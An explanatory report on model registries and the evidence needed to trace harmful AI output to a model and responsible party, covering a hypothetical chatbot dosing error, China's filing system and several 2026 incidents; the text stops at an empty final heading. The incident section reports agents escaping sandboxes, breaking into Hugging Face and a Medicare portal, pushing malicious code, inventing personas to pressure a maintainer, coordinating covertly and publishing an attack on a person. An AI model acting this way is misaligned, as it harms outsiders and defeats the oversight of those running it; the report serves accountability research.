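# Model registries and tracing harmful AI behaviour to its source

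## What does it take to trace an AI system's harmful behaviour to its source?

A model registry is a database of AI models, services or developers kept by or for a government. China announced one in 2021, the European Union's AI Act of 2024 provides for another, and researchers have proposed more, partly to establish accountability after harm. In *AI Model Registries*, McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024) suggest linking a registry to compulsory incident reports so that officials could match each incident to a registered model.

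That matching comes near the end of a longer search, called a trace. A trace starts with someone who has been harmed and goes back through what the AI system did, the service it ran on and the settings around it, until it reaches a particular model and the people responsible for it. How far it gets depends mostly on records held by private companies.

### The parts of an AI system

In practice, an AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training sets these weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes a first stage of training on billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This stage produces a base model, a general model from which people make other versions. Developing a leading system from scratch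 now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so few organisations do it and a great many build on the results.

Mostly they build by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on additional data. A fine-tune is the version that comes out. Somebody else can then fine-tune the fine-tune, and the record of which model came from which is the lineage. (Labs also fine-tune their own base models before outsiders see them. For tracing purposes, the general model that a lab puts out can count as the base model of whatever others make from it.)

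The same weights can behave differently under different configurations. The configuration is everything around the weights when the model runs, including the standing instructions (the "system prompt"), the tools, the documents that the system retrieves, the filters, the serving software, and sampling settings such as temperature, which controls how random the answers are. Bengio and colleagues distinguish OpenAI's GPT-5, which is a model, from ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing. A complaint about ChatGPT therefore doesn't identify which model was involved.

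A model's developer is whoever trained or altered it, and its deployer is whoever offers it to users or runs it for their own purposes. One company can be both, but a shop's customer service chatbot may well run on another company's model. Some developers keep their weights private and sell access to the model over the internet. Others publish open weights, which anyone can download, run and alter, so these developers may not know who deploys their models.

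Engineers also use "model registry" to mean a private version-control database, a distinction that Convergence Analysis, an AI policy research group, explained in its 2024 review of AI regulation. MLflow's *Model Registry*, a typical example, keeps a company's models in one place, with version numbers, tags and a link to the training run that produced each model. For some steps of a trace, this private database is much better evidence than a government registry, but governments don't normally hold a copy.

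### One wrong dose, followed back

A trace runs through seven points: the harmful event, the output or action, the service and account, the configuration, the fine-tune, the base model, and the responsible party. Each link between one point and the next needs its own evidence.

A woman with rheumatoid arthritis asks the chatbot on her pharmacy chain's website how to take her methotrexate. Patients with her condition take the drug once a week, but the chatbot tells her to take 15 mg once a day. She follows the answer, and a week later she is in hospital. Four companies were involved in producing that answer. The pharmacy chain runs the website. A software firm built the chatbot and fine-tuned its model on pharmacists' replies to old customer questions. A hosting company runs the fine-tuned model on its machines, under the software firm's account. A lab trained the base model and published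 its weights.

Investigators first have to connect the illness to the output. They need her medical records, to show that the daily dose made her ill, and a record of the conversation. The pharmacy's timestamped chat log is better than a screenshot, which may leave out an earlier message in which she mistyped her prescription. Somebody also has to notice that something went wrong. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of production incidents.

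Tracing the output to the service and account looks easy here, since the pharmacy's name is at the top of the page. The pharmacy's contract leads to the software firm, and the hosting company's log shows a call from that firm's account at the right minute. A scam phone call by an AI agent (a system that uses tools to act on its own) comes with no such name. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes how the evidence is split in such cases. The victim sees the harmful behaviour but not the model calls behind it. The vendor that hosts the model has a log tying every call to an account but can't see what the calls led to, so neither the victim nor the vendor alone can link the behaviour to an account.

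Under one proposal, an authorised body would plant a distinctive marker, such as an odd reference code, in material the agent is about to read, then ask the vendor to search a narrow window of its logs for that marker. This works only while the agent is still active, and it can't trace agents whose operators run the model entirely on their own machines, because no vendor has logs to search.

Investigators want to know how the system was configured when the model gave its answer. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists the evidence: the system prompt, the user's prompts, any outside information the system fetched, the model's written reasoning, records from each tool, and runtime details such as temperature and random seed. In the pharmacy case, this evidence would show that the chatbot had retrieved a dosing leaflet from the chain's own files, and that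 an employee had switched off a filter for dangerous doses after complaints about false alarms.

Companies keep such records for a limited time, if at all. Ezell and colleagues reported that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers an arrangement under which the companies normally stored nothing. If the woman spends five weeks in hospital before she complains, a log kept for 30 days will already have been deleted.

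Linking the configuration to the fine-tune requires knowing the exact version. The hosting company's log may show only a label such as "pharmacy-assistant", and the software firm may have moved that label to new weights twice since spring. Investigators need a version number fixed to one set of weights and a change log recording what the firm altered and when, both of which the engineers' kind of registry can provide.

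To trace the fine-tune to its base model, investigators need a record of its lineage, either the software firm's training records or the licence under which it took the lab's weights. The firm may have lost those records or have reasons to misstate them, in which case investigators need evidence from the model itself. A fingerprint is a measurable trait of a model's weights or behaviour that helps to identify the model or its descendants, though nobody put it there for that purpose. A match is only probabilistic evidence. A watermark is a detectable pattern that someone deliberately places in a model's outputs, so it helps only if they did so in advance.

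The literature uses "fingerprint" and "watermark" inconsistently. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that one team's "instructional fingerprinting" is much the same mechanism as another team's "backdoor watermarking". The paper itself extends "watermark" to marks in weights and training data.

Unlike the other links, the last one, to the responsible party, requires contracts, company records and a legal rule that assigns duties, as well as technical evidence.

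### Identity, responsibility and cause

If every technical link holds, investigators will know that version 12 of the software firm's fine-tune, made from the lab's March release, gave the answer. They will still need to determine who is responsible and why the answer was wrong.

Responsibility depends on each party's role. The EU's AI Act calls a party a deployer if it uses an AI system "under its authority", and a provider if it develops a system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name or trademark. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) gives some rules for applying those definitions to real cases: for instance, an organisation that runs a system on other people is the deployer, and a party that the material names but doesn't show acting in the incident gets no role. Under these rules, the pharmacy chain is the deployer. The software firm looks like the provider, at least if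 it sells the chatbot under its own name. The product contains the lab's weights, but the lab did not put this chatbot on the market, so its responsibility would need a separate argument. None of these roles amounts to fault. If the software firm's contract had forbidden dosage advice, the assessment of fault would change even though the facts about the model stayed the same.

Finding the cause is a separate task, which requires testing what would have happened under different conditions. The leaflet may have had a misprint, training on the pharmacists' old replies, which were full of abbreviations, may have led the fine-tuned model to confuse daily and weekly doses, or the base model may have confused them from the start. Investigators can run the same question with a corrected leaflet, then with the filter on, then with the base model in place of the fine-tuned one. *Who Gets Credit or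 Blame?* (2025) applies the same reasoning to training, estimating how a model would have behaved if a given stage of training had not taken place.

Harmful behaviour may have more than one source. If the misprint got through only because the filter was off, correcting the misprint or turning on the filter would have prevented the harm, so both faults are causes. Ezell and colleagues accordingly treat incidents as the product of a chain of causes in the system's design, its surroundings and the agent's handling of the task.

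Investigators can identify the model responsible for harmful behaviour without knowing why it behaved that way. When an April 2025 update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering, the company knew exactly which update was responsible but could only offer a hypothesis about why. Investigators can also find a cause outside the model, such as a misprint in a pharmacy's files, and anyone who finds it can correct it the same day without knowing which lab trained the model.

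Some evidence suggests that it is harder to establish why an AI agent acted than to establish that it did. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) tabulates incidents documented in 2026 and separately rates confidence that an autonomous agent performed the actions and confidence in the stated reason. Confidence in the actor is a plain "high" for 13 of the 16 entries. Confidence in the reason is high for only one entry, an economic experiment on pricing, and is medium for seven and low for eight.

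The high ratings for the actor probably overstate how well harmful behaviour can be traced. Most of the entries rely on disclosures by developers, who examined their own systems using their own logs and so started with far more information than the pharmacy patient's lawyer has. Finding that an AI agent did something is also less specific than finding that version 12 did it.

### From an identifier to a record

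An official who has a model's name or number can use a registry to look up who developed it, what they declared about it and how to contact them. McKernon and colleagues compare this with company registration, which requires a firm to name an agent who can accept legal papers, because it is hard to start a lawsuit without one. If a base model comes from a foreign lab with no local office, having such a contact could save months.

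But the identifier has to come from outside the registry, as it does in the older case of medical devices. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Global Unique Device Identification Database (GUDID)* is a reference catalogue of devices, with each record keyed by a device identifier. The sample barcode on the National Library of Medicine's *About AccessGUDID* page has the device identifier 12345678901234, the lot number A1234 and the serial number 1234. The database includes the device identifier but not the lot or serial number. Somebody therefore needs the box to look up the product and its maker, and still has to look elsewhere for the history of the batch.

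A chatbot's answer doesn't come with a label identifying the system that produced it. The woman in hospital has only a few lines of text and the name of a pharmacy. Incident reporting doesn't solve this, because the forms have fields for the identifier too. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the European Commission's template focuses on a system's ID number in the EU database, its serial or batch number, and its software and firmware versions. The software firm could fill in those fields. The pharmacy might be able to fill in some of them after a few telephone calls, but the patient couldn't fill in any.

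Even a correct identifier may lead to a record at the wrong level. If a registry lists only the lab's base model, the lookup identifies only the lab, even though other companies are responsible for the fine-tune and the switched-off filter.

### What the chain does to the odds

Five links connect the harmful event to the base model, and every link matters. Suppose, for illustration, that each holds 90% of the time, independently of the others. All five would then hold about 59% of the time. If four held 99% of the time and one held 50%, all five would hold about 48% of the time. For all five to hold 90% of the time, each would have to hold about 98% of the time.

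The calculation assumes that links fail independently, but a single deleted log can destroy the evidence for the account, the configuration and the version together. When failures cluster like this, more of the other traces stay intact. If each link still holds 90% of the time, the true share of complete traces could be anywhere from 50%, if no two links ever fail in the same case, to 90%, if they always fail together. The calculation also assumes that a broken link visibly ends the trace. A wrong version number or a false claim of lineage can instead go unnoticed and lead the trace to the wrong company.

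A registry helps most directly with the sixth link, from the base model to the responsible party. If that link succeeds 90% of the time, the total falls to 53%. A registry that raised it to 100% would bring the total back only to 59%, because the other 41% of cases fail before anybody has correctly identified a base model to look up. If keeping logs for longer raised three of the earlier links to 97%, the total would rise from 53% to 67% without any improvement to the registry.

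## How have real incidents been traced to a model so far?

Some of the best-documented incidents date from the summer of 2026, when AI agents under test or in training acted against outsiders on the open internet. In each case, the organisation running the agents eventually traced the incident to them using records that only it had. Tracing has been less successful when the person running an agent stayed hidden or when criminals used someone else's account.

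### A test at the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities. In July 2026 it was running a hacking exercise in which an agent had to find a protected piece of data on a simulated network. AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models, with internet access for the agents and the developers' misuse filters switched off.

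On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes. They found that the agent had submitted malicious code to a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review software. It had also invented several people to press the project's maintainer into accepting the code, but the maintainer refused. Within an hour of the alert, AISI had stopped every run and isolated the machines involved.

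Identifying the model was easy. AISI had chosen the model for each run, so anyone who found a run's transcript (the record of what the agent wrote and did) also knew which model had produced it. Over the following hours and days, staff then checked all 122 runs, using both automated scanning and reading, and counted 19 actions outside the limits of the test. Seventeen were by Claude Mythos 5, a model made by the US lab Anthropic, and the other two came from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI published its findings on 4 August, a week after the alert. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports such actions in nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs.

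This is close to the best case for a trace, but nobody noticed the behaviour until three days after it began on 25 July. The alert came from general network monitoring because AISI was not monitoring the evaluation itself as it ran. The institute has since been auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour it may have missed.

The maintainer was in a much worse position to investigate, because GitHub showed only a proposed code change and some accounts under invented names, and the agent had been using Tor. One agent also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Several runs could therefore share a single GitHub account. GitHub could group the actions by account, but only someone with AISI's transcripts could sort them by run and by model.

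AISI would have learned nothing new from a registry entry for Mythos 5, and the maintainer had no model name to look up. Even if the maintainer had guessed the name, the entry would have described the wrong system, or at least been incomplete, since AISI says the models it tested were not commercially available in the configurations it used.

Explaining the behaviour took far longer than identifying the model. On 23 October, almost three months after the alert, AISI (2026) published a separate inquiry into why Mythos 5 had acted as it did. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the scenario in simulation for the technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on grounds the researchers considered invalid, that the people it was targeting were part of the exercise. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, if the researchers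 asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people.

Some of this had little to do with Mythos 5 itself. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar but less prominent results in models from other providers. AISI's set-up also contributed, because in a number of runs a faulty task prompt led the agent to believe, wrongly, that it had to go beyond its intended scope to solve the challenge. But agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions, so the faulty prompt can't be the whole explanation.

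### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Earlier the same month, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for download, couldn't identify the model behind an intrusion it had found in its systems, even though it had good logs. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, said that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the intrusion from start to finish.

The company had a large volume of the attacker's commands to work from, and inferred that the agent was running inside software built for security research. That inference concerns the agent's configuration. The disclosure described the model itself as "still not known". Willison (2026) quoted those words a week later in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*.

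SC Media reported that Hugging Face first tried to analyse the many attack commands with commercial models, but their safety filters interfered. It then switched to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. This helped Hugging Face work out what the intruder had done, but not whose model the intruder was using.

OpenAI gave that answer on 21 July, five days after the disclosure. While taking a cybersecurity test, its agents had broken out of their isolated environment and entered Hugging Face's systems to steal the answers. OpenAI's later technical report says that the company had itself detected the unexpected behaviour and investigated it. Two models took part, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that OpenAI used only internally. The report attributes much of the activity to the research model.

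A registry of released models would not have included that research model, because OpenAI had not released it. Even if the registry had also covered unreleased models, Hugging Face would have needed a way to match the commands in its logs to one entry among many. An emergency contact at each major lab might have been more useful, since Hugging Face could have asked every lab whether it had been running a test that week.

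OpenAI had little to gain by admitting to an attack that nobody had attributed to it, so its admission is good evidence of who was responsible. Outsiders have more difficulty checking the finer details. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the incident using transcripts from OpenAI. It found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had been communicating through an unauthorised message board. METR had noted in an earlier report that its data was incomplete, and OpenAI sent a fuller set in mid-August.

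Redwood Research, an AI safety group, says it received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and praises OpenAI's cooperation. It also says that confirming OpenAI's report was outside the scope of the investigation. An outsider can therefore be confident that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but somewhat less confident about which of the two models did what.

### The Medicare portal

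In the Australian case, the trace began with the developer, which found the incident in its own records and then had to tell the victim.

At around 4 or 5 a.m. Australian Eastern Standard Time on 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The internal agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models and was assigned to research medical spending. It had already failed to get non-public data from another agency, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It retrieved both public and non-public data from the Medicare portal.

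Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff there found the email the following afternoon, during their daily check of the inbox. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September, and word reached the prime minister's office nine days after the email was sent.

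The email arrived 83 days after the breach. Up to 54 days passed before OpenAI had documented the incident, and another 29 before it told anyone at Services Australia. Knowing which model was involved would not have shortened either delay. Even if the Australian government had kept a registry listing OpenAI's models and contact details, Services Australia would have had no reason to consult it before 11 September. A government contact for urgent warnings from foreign developers might have saved time, because they would not have had to use a public inbox.

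In the passages of the email that Information Age quotes, the company identifies the source only as "an OpenAI model", without a name or version. That was enough to establish who was responsible for running the agent, and OpenAI later apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) for unauthorised access by its models during internal training and evaluation. But an investigator would need more detail to find out whether a version now on sale shared the same tendency.

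Even the agent's actions have been disputed. The government said that the agent had found a way around blocks that repeatedly refused its requests. However, Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, reported that archived copies of the site showed its own code directing visitors to an address that required no login. As of late September, neither the government nor OpenAI had released the agent's activity logs.

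These accounts may be compatible. OpenAI wrote in its email that the model had needed no private account or password, which fits an open address. But it also wrote that the model had made the server carry out instructions, read internal program files and create a small test file. If so, the agent did more than open a page that somebody had forgotten to protect. The logs could settle this, but an archived web page can't, because it records how the site worked and not what a particular visitor did.

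Outsiders connected some related activity to OpenAI without those logs. Transluce, an AI research organisation, examined public records from urlquery.net, a service that opens web addresses and scans them for threats. Agents had been using it to get around limits on their internet access. In *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) found three attempts to hack public data providers. They linked two of these, including one against the Institute of Health and Welfare, to a group of agents that had been leaving notes on a public wiki. OpenAI had already confirmed that those agents were its own.

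The link rests on shared targets, tactics and timing. For example, thousands of requests using the same technique began in mid-April, then collapsed on the same day as the activity on the wiki did. This would be expected if a single organisation had switched the agents off, but it isn't proof. Without OpenAI's earlier admission, the researchers could have shown that two sets of agents probably belonged together, but not whose they were.

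Cable and colleagues date the attempt against the Institute of Health and Welfare to 20 and 21 June, after the Medicare breach. It therefore can't be the failed attempt that came just before the breach, and there must have been more activity than those records contain. Cable and colleagues warn that the public records are incomplete. Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues (2026) had the same problem in *Rogue Agents Investigation*, for which their security firm spent 48 hours on the case using only public data. Some of the agents' methods had erased records or made them inaccessible, so the team could not rule out that agents had reached sensitive data.

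### An agent whose operator stayed anonymous

In all three of these cases a large organisation was running the agents and eventually said so. Scott Shambaugh had no such organisation to turn to in February 2026, when he turned down a code change from an AI agent's account and the agent responded by publishing a blog post attacking him by name. Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. He described the episode in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026).

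The output and the account that had submitted the code were both easy to find, since the agent had put the output on the public web, but neither identified a model or a person. The agent appeared to be running on OpenClaw, free software that lets people run an agent on their own computers with whichever model they choose, so knowing the software did little to narrow down the model.

Later that month the operator, still anonymous, contacted Shambaugh and said that the agent had switched between models from several providers so that no single company could see everything it was doing. The operator also said they had not told it to write the attack. Both claims came from the person with the most reason to play down their own part, but switching between providers is technically easy and would explain why none of them came forward.

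If it is true, there may not be a single model responsible. One model might have read Shambaugh's refusal, another researched him, and a third written the post. Each provider would have held a few pieces of the conversation under an account that looked unremarkable. A provider could try to trace the post by searching its stored outputs for a distinctive sentence, but only if it had kept those outputs and was willing to search them.

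A model registry would have given Shambaugh a list of companies to write to, but he still would not have known which one to ask. He most needed to find the operator, who had not trained any model and would not normally appear in the registry.

### Malware that names its model

The model used by some malicious programs is easy to identify because their code contains its name. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025) describes several such programs. One experimental program contained a key for Google's Gemini model. A key is a string of characters that identifies a customer's account to the company running a model. Another program sent requests to a version of Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, through Hugging Face's online service.

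A model's name in the code is better evidence than anything Hugging Face or Shambaugh had at the start. It shows which model the program was written to call, but not whether the call succeeded or whether the service sent every call to the same weights. It also doesn't identify the program's author. Google attributed the program that used Qwen to APT28, a hacking group linked to Russian military intelligence, but could not have done so from the model's name alone.

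The case also shows how a correct registry entry could lead investigators to the wrong company. An entry for Qwen would name Alibaba as the developer, but the requests went through Hugging Face, so an investigator would look there first for records of the accounts.

The key is often more useful than the name, since it leads to an account. In *Prompts as Code & Embedded Keys* (2025), SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, looked for malware by searching a large archive of suspicious files for the recognisable sequences of characters that some providers include in their keys. The search found more than 7,000 files containing over 6,000 different keys, but almost all of the files were harmless software whose developers had left a key inside, so a key by itself is weak evidence of malice.

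One program that the researchers judged malicious used an OpenAI interface that the company had retired in November 2023, so it was probably written before then. A developer's change log can include this kind of retirement date, but a registry entry usually wouldn't.

If an account's key was stolen, the provider's log leads to another victim instead of the attacker. The program that called Qwen carried 284 Hugging Face keys, according to SentinelLABS, so blocking one account would not have stopped it.

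CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned on 24 November of a marked rise in attacks since September. Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to commercial models. When access is resold, the developer may have a complete log of the attack, but under the name of a customer who knows nothing about the target. Investigators then need the reseller's records, which an illicit reseller has good reason not to keep. If the attacker runs an open model on their own machine, no provider has a log of the attack.

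### What incident collections record

Public collections of incidents have all these gaps too. The AI Incident Database, which gathers news and other reports about harm from AI, lists the AISI test as Incident 1633. The entry is dated 26 July 2026, links to four reports and includes Claude among the names attached to it. One of the reports is by AISI, which also matched the transcripts to the models. The entry makes the finding easier to look up but doesn't independently confirm it.

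The database's editors record an alleged developer and an alleged deployer for each incident. Where no such disclosure exists, they have less information, and for many scams and faked videos they have had to enter some version of "unknown".

The share of published cases with a named model overstates how often a victim could expect to learn which model was involved. In the summer's three agent incidents, and in most of those that Lemieux and Abouzeid tabulated, the organisation running the agents disclosed its own part. If a developer never reviewed its old runs, or reviewed them and kept quiet, the incident would have an unknown source or go unrecorded.

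More detailed reporting forms would help in only some of these cases. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, published a common reporting framework for AI incidents in February 2025, with 29 criteria intended to make reports comparable across countries. AISI could have named the exact model on such a form within a day. Hugging Face would have had to wait for OpenAI, and Shambaugh could have described the blog post and the account but not the model. A way to make providers search their logs would be more useful to people in Shambaugh's position.

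## How does China's filing system tie a product to a model?

A chatbot or image generator offered to the Chinese public has to display the name of the model behind it and an official number. Anyone can look up the number on a list published by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator. A user harmed by the product therefore starts with an identifier, which neither Scott Shambaugh nor Hugging Face had. How much the user can learn from it depends on which of several procedures it was issued under. These procedures overlap because the CAC has kept adding rules without removing the old ones.

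### How the layers built up

The first layer was a registry of algorithms, created in March 2022 for recommendation services such as news feeds, search rankings and short-video apps. *AI企业出海（二）*, a guide from the law firm Han Kun (Liu, Duan and colleagues, 2026), quotes the governing article, which gave providers ten working days after launch to submit their name, the form and field of the service, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment and a text for publication. The duty covers services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capability". Lawyers take that phrase to include practically any generative AI product open to the public.

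Sheehan and Du (2022), in *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, compared the first published entries with the registry's user manual. Most entries were a single page of short answers. The entry for the "hot search" list on Weibo, a social media site, described an algorithm that adds up three kinds of popularity and multiplies the sum by an "interaction rate coefficient", which an outsider could have roughly guessed. The manual showed that companies gave the government more than was published, including the name and source of each dataset used in training. Sheehan and Du found no sign that officials received the algorithm itself or its code.

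China's rules on "deep synthesis", meaning AI that generates or alters text, images, voices and video, took effect in January 2023. They divide companies into service providers, which offer a product to users, and technical supporters, which supply the technology. The law firm Zhong Lun writes in *Deciphering the AIGC Compliance Blueprint (Part II)* that a company that buys the technology must still file its own service, even if its supplier has filed. A company in both roles files twice. In *AI合规实务文章系列(一)*, another law firm, Guantao, counted 1,919 deep-synthesis entries published by the CAC by August 2024, with about three service providers for every technical supporter.

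That split helps with tracing because it distinguishes the company facing the user from the company behind the technology. But the entries describe algorithms, and one entry can stay in place through many versions of a model.

The third layer, the CAC's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法*, or interim measures on generative AI, took effect in August 2023. The measures added little for companies to file, repeating the existing duties to carry out a security assessment and file the algorithm. But officials also set up a second, much harder procedure for generative models, which ran alongside the first. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, a 2024 article by Bit Wise for the newsletter ChinaTalk, describes this procedure, drawing on official documents and interviews with Chinese lawyers who had taken companies through it. The lawyers described the old algorithm filing as largely a formality. Under the new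 procedure, officials tested the model, often more than once. One lawyer explained that "practice started first" and that formal law might follow.

From here on, "filing" (备案) means this harder procedure, and "registration" (登记) means a lighter one for applications that call an already filed model.

### What officials see before launch

Companies submit a lot of material that the public never sees. *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide for local firms from Guangzhou's industry bureau, lists the required materials, which include descriptions of the service, its algorithm, its training data and its content review. Companies also submit the user agreement, privacy policy, annotation rules, a list of blocked keywords and test questions. Filings, unlike registrations, also require a safety assessment report.

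The guide also calls for two kinds of test account, one with the company's extra filtering and one without. Comparing them shows what the model does by itself and what the filters block. That comparison would have been very useful in the methotrexate case. But officials using these accounts see the service only as it was on the day of the test, and the pharmacy's employee could have switched off the dose filter months later.

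For a filing, the provincial office checks the documents and tests the service, then the national office reviews both again and issues the number. Bit Wise cites accounts that companies sometimes had to fine-tune a model repeatedly before officials were satisfied. The lawyers disagreed about who did the testing. Some said the provincial offices did it, others said those offices only passed documents to the national office, and a few said the CAC hired outside agencies to do it.

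Registration is mainly local, with no uniform national checklist. *The Complete Guide to China's AIGC Registration* (Sabio, 2026), written for AppInChina, a consultancy that sells help with the procedure, describes a typical set of documents. The set includes the underlying model's name, developer and filing number, proof of the filing, and an explanation of the application's prompts, retrieved data, plug-ins and agents. If local offices collect all this, they have a record of which application runs on which model and at least a rough description of the application's configuration. An injured user can't consult that record, and a description written before launch won't show what the operator changed afterwards.

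### The number on the product

The CAC set out the most important rule for tracing in its November 2026 notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Live applications must identify the filed or registered service they use, in a prominent place or on the product's details page, by giving the model's name and either its filing number or the "launch number" given to a registered application. Local offices register applications that call a filed model directly, through an API (an interface that lets one program use another) or by other means.

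As of 31 October 2026, China had 1,245 filed services and 955 registered applications. MLex's *China registers 439 generative AI services under interim rules, says Internet regulator* (2025) gives the June 2025 figures as 439 and 233, so filings nearly tripled in 16 months and registrations quadrupled. In September and October 2026, local offices registered 224 applications, against 133 new filings. Many of the products people use will therefore be registered applications, one step removed from the filed model.

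For those products, a filing number leads an investigator to a filed service, but a launch number leads only to the application, so the investigator has to rely on the displayed name to find the model. Names can be misleading, however. Sabio's selection of registered applications from the official list for May and June 2026 includes 格力智能大模型 ("Gree intelligent large model"), from the household appliance maker Gree. Despite the name, Gree registered it as an application that calls an already filed model. An investigator who took the name literally would ask Gree for model weights it probably doesn't have.

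The national list also lags behind completed filings. The CAC published the September and October additions on 20 November, so a service that completed its filing on 1 September could have waited 80 days to appear on the list. Provincial offices announce some filings sooner. Beijing announced six new filings on 28 October, bringing its total to 325, as Qianlong reported in *北京新增6款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务* (2026).

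### From one number to its entry

ZKH, a Shanghai company that sells industrial supplies, offers a chatbot called AI行家助手 ("AI expert assistant"), which answers questions about products and tracks orders. In an advertisement on the news site Huanqiu (2025), the company announced that its model 行家玲珑 (Hangjia Linglong) had completed its filing that September. The company gave a filing number beginning "Shanghai-ZhenKu" and said its AI agents share one technical base.

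Suppose the chatbot recommends gloves that dissolve in the solvent a customer is handling. The customer finds the number on the product page and looks it up. The entry gives the model's name, the company that filed it, the place, the date and the number. That is enough to direct a complaint or a lawyer's letter to ZKH Industrial Supply (Shanghai). (The number alone nearly does that, as it starts with the city and the company's name.)

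The entry leaves out most of what an engineer would ask for next. It has no version number, so the customer can't tell whether the model that gave the answer is the one officials tested in 2025. It doesn't include the model's weights or a hash of them, a short code computed from the weights that changes if anyone alters them. It also omits the chatbot's system prompt, filters and product database, though the database would be an obvious place to look for the cause of a wrong recommendation about gloves.

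The public entry also doesn't show a model's lineage. ZKH calls its model self-developed, but a company might use that phrase for a base model it trained from scratch or for a fine-tune of someone else's. The same gap affects larger companies. The Beijing Municipal Government reported in *Beijing's First Foreign-Invested Enterprise's Large Model Passes State Filing* (2025) that Mercedes-Benz's Chinese sales company had completed a filing for its in-car virtual assistant, and named that company as the developer. It added that the assistant uses AI generation from Skylark, a model belonging to the Chinese internet company Douyin. A driver who looked up the filing would find the carmaker but would need the press release to learn about Douyin.

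Collecting lineage wouldn't be hard. Peking University's *校内大模型项目登记表* (2026), an internal form for AI projects on campus, asks anyone who has fine-tuned a model to name the base model, give its official website and tick whether it is Chinese or foreign. If the base model has a filing, the form also asks for the filing number, the date and the company that filed it. Adding these boxes to the public list would let readers follow a chain of filings back to its start. A box for the version would be just as important, but both the public list and that part of the university's form lack one.

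Companies are supposed to keep their filings up to date, and the 2023 measures refer to procedures for changing and cancelling them. In September and October 2026, the CAC reported changed details for only one of the more than 1,100 services on its list. Developers update models far more often than that. Some may report updates to officials privately, but the public list evidently doesn't track them.

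### When an altered model needs its own filing

Whether a fine-tuned model gets its own entry depends on where the line falls between needing only registration and needing a filing. Zhu and Lü (2026), in *企业AI备案了吗？*, an article for the law firm Jincheng Tongda, say registration is normally enough for prompt design, workflow, output formatting and connecting a knowledge base. A company must file if it trains a model from scratch, and usually also if it runs an unfiled open-weight model on its own servers and offers it to the public under its own name.

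Fine-tuning a filed model falls between those cases. Zhu and Lü write that substantial training or restructuring can create a separate service under the company's own control, which then needs its own filing, but that no public rule sets a threshold for fine-tuning. They suggest looking at whether the weights changed, whether the model's abilities changed materially, who controls the model and who answers for its output. Sabio is stricter and expects a filing if a company changes the weights at all, including by LoRA (a cheap form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on to the weights) or distillation (training one model on another's outputs).

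They also seem to differ on the common case of a company that downloads an open-weight model its developer has already filed and runs it unaltered on its own machines. Zhu and Lü mention self-hosting as a trigger only for unfiled models, whereas Sabio lists independent deployment of any open-source model. A cautious company would ask its local office, though different offices might well give different answers.

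Under either reading, the software firm in the methotrexate case would probably have needed its own filing if it had operated in China, because it had fine-tuned its model and controlled the result. The number on the pharmacy's website could then have led to the software firm, which is much better than stopping at the lab. It would still not have led to version 12, the misprinted leaflet or the switched-off filter.

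The link from product to model is reliable only if companies describe their products truthfully. A filing takes far more time and work than a registration, so a company that has lightly fine-tuned a model has a reason to claim that its product only calls someone else's model through an API. Sabio lists this misdescription among the common mistakes in applications, along with relying on a version of the model that the filing doesn't cover. If officials miss the misdescription, the displayed number will identify a model and developer that didn't produce the output.

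### Labels inside files

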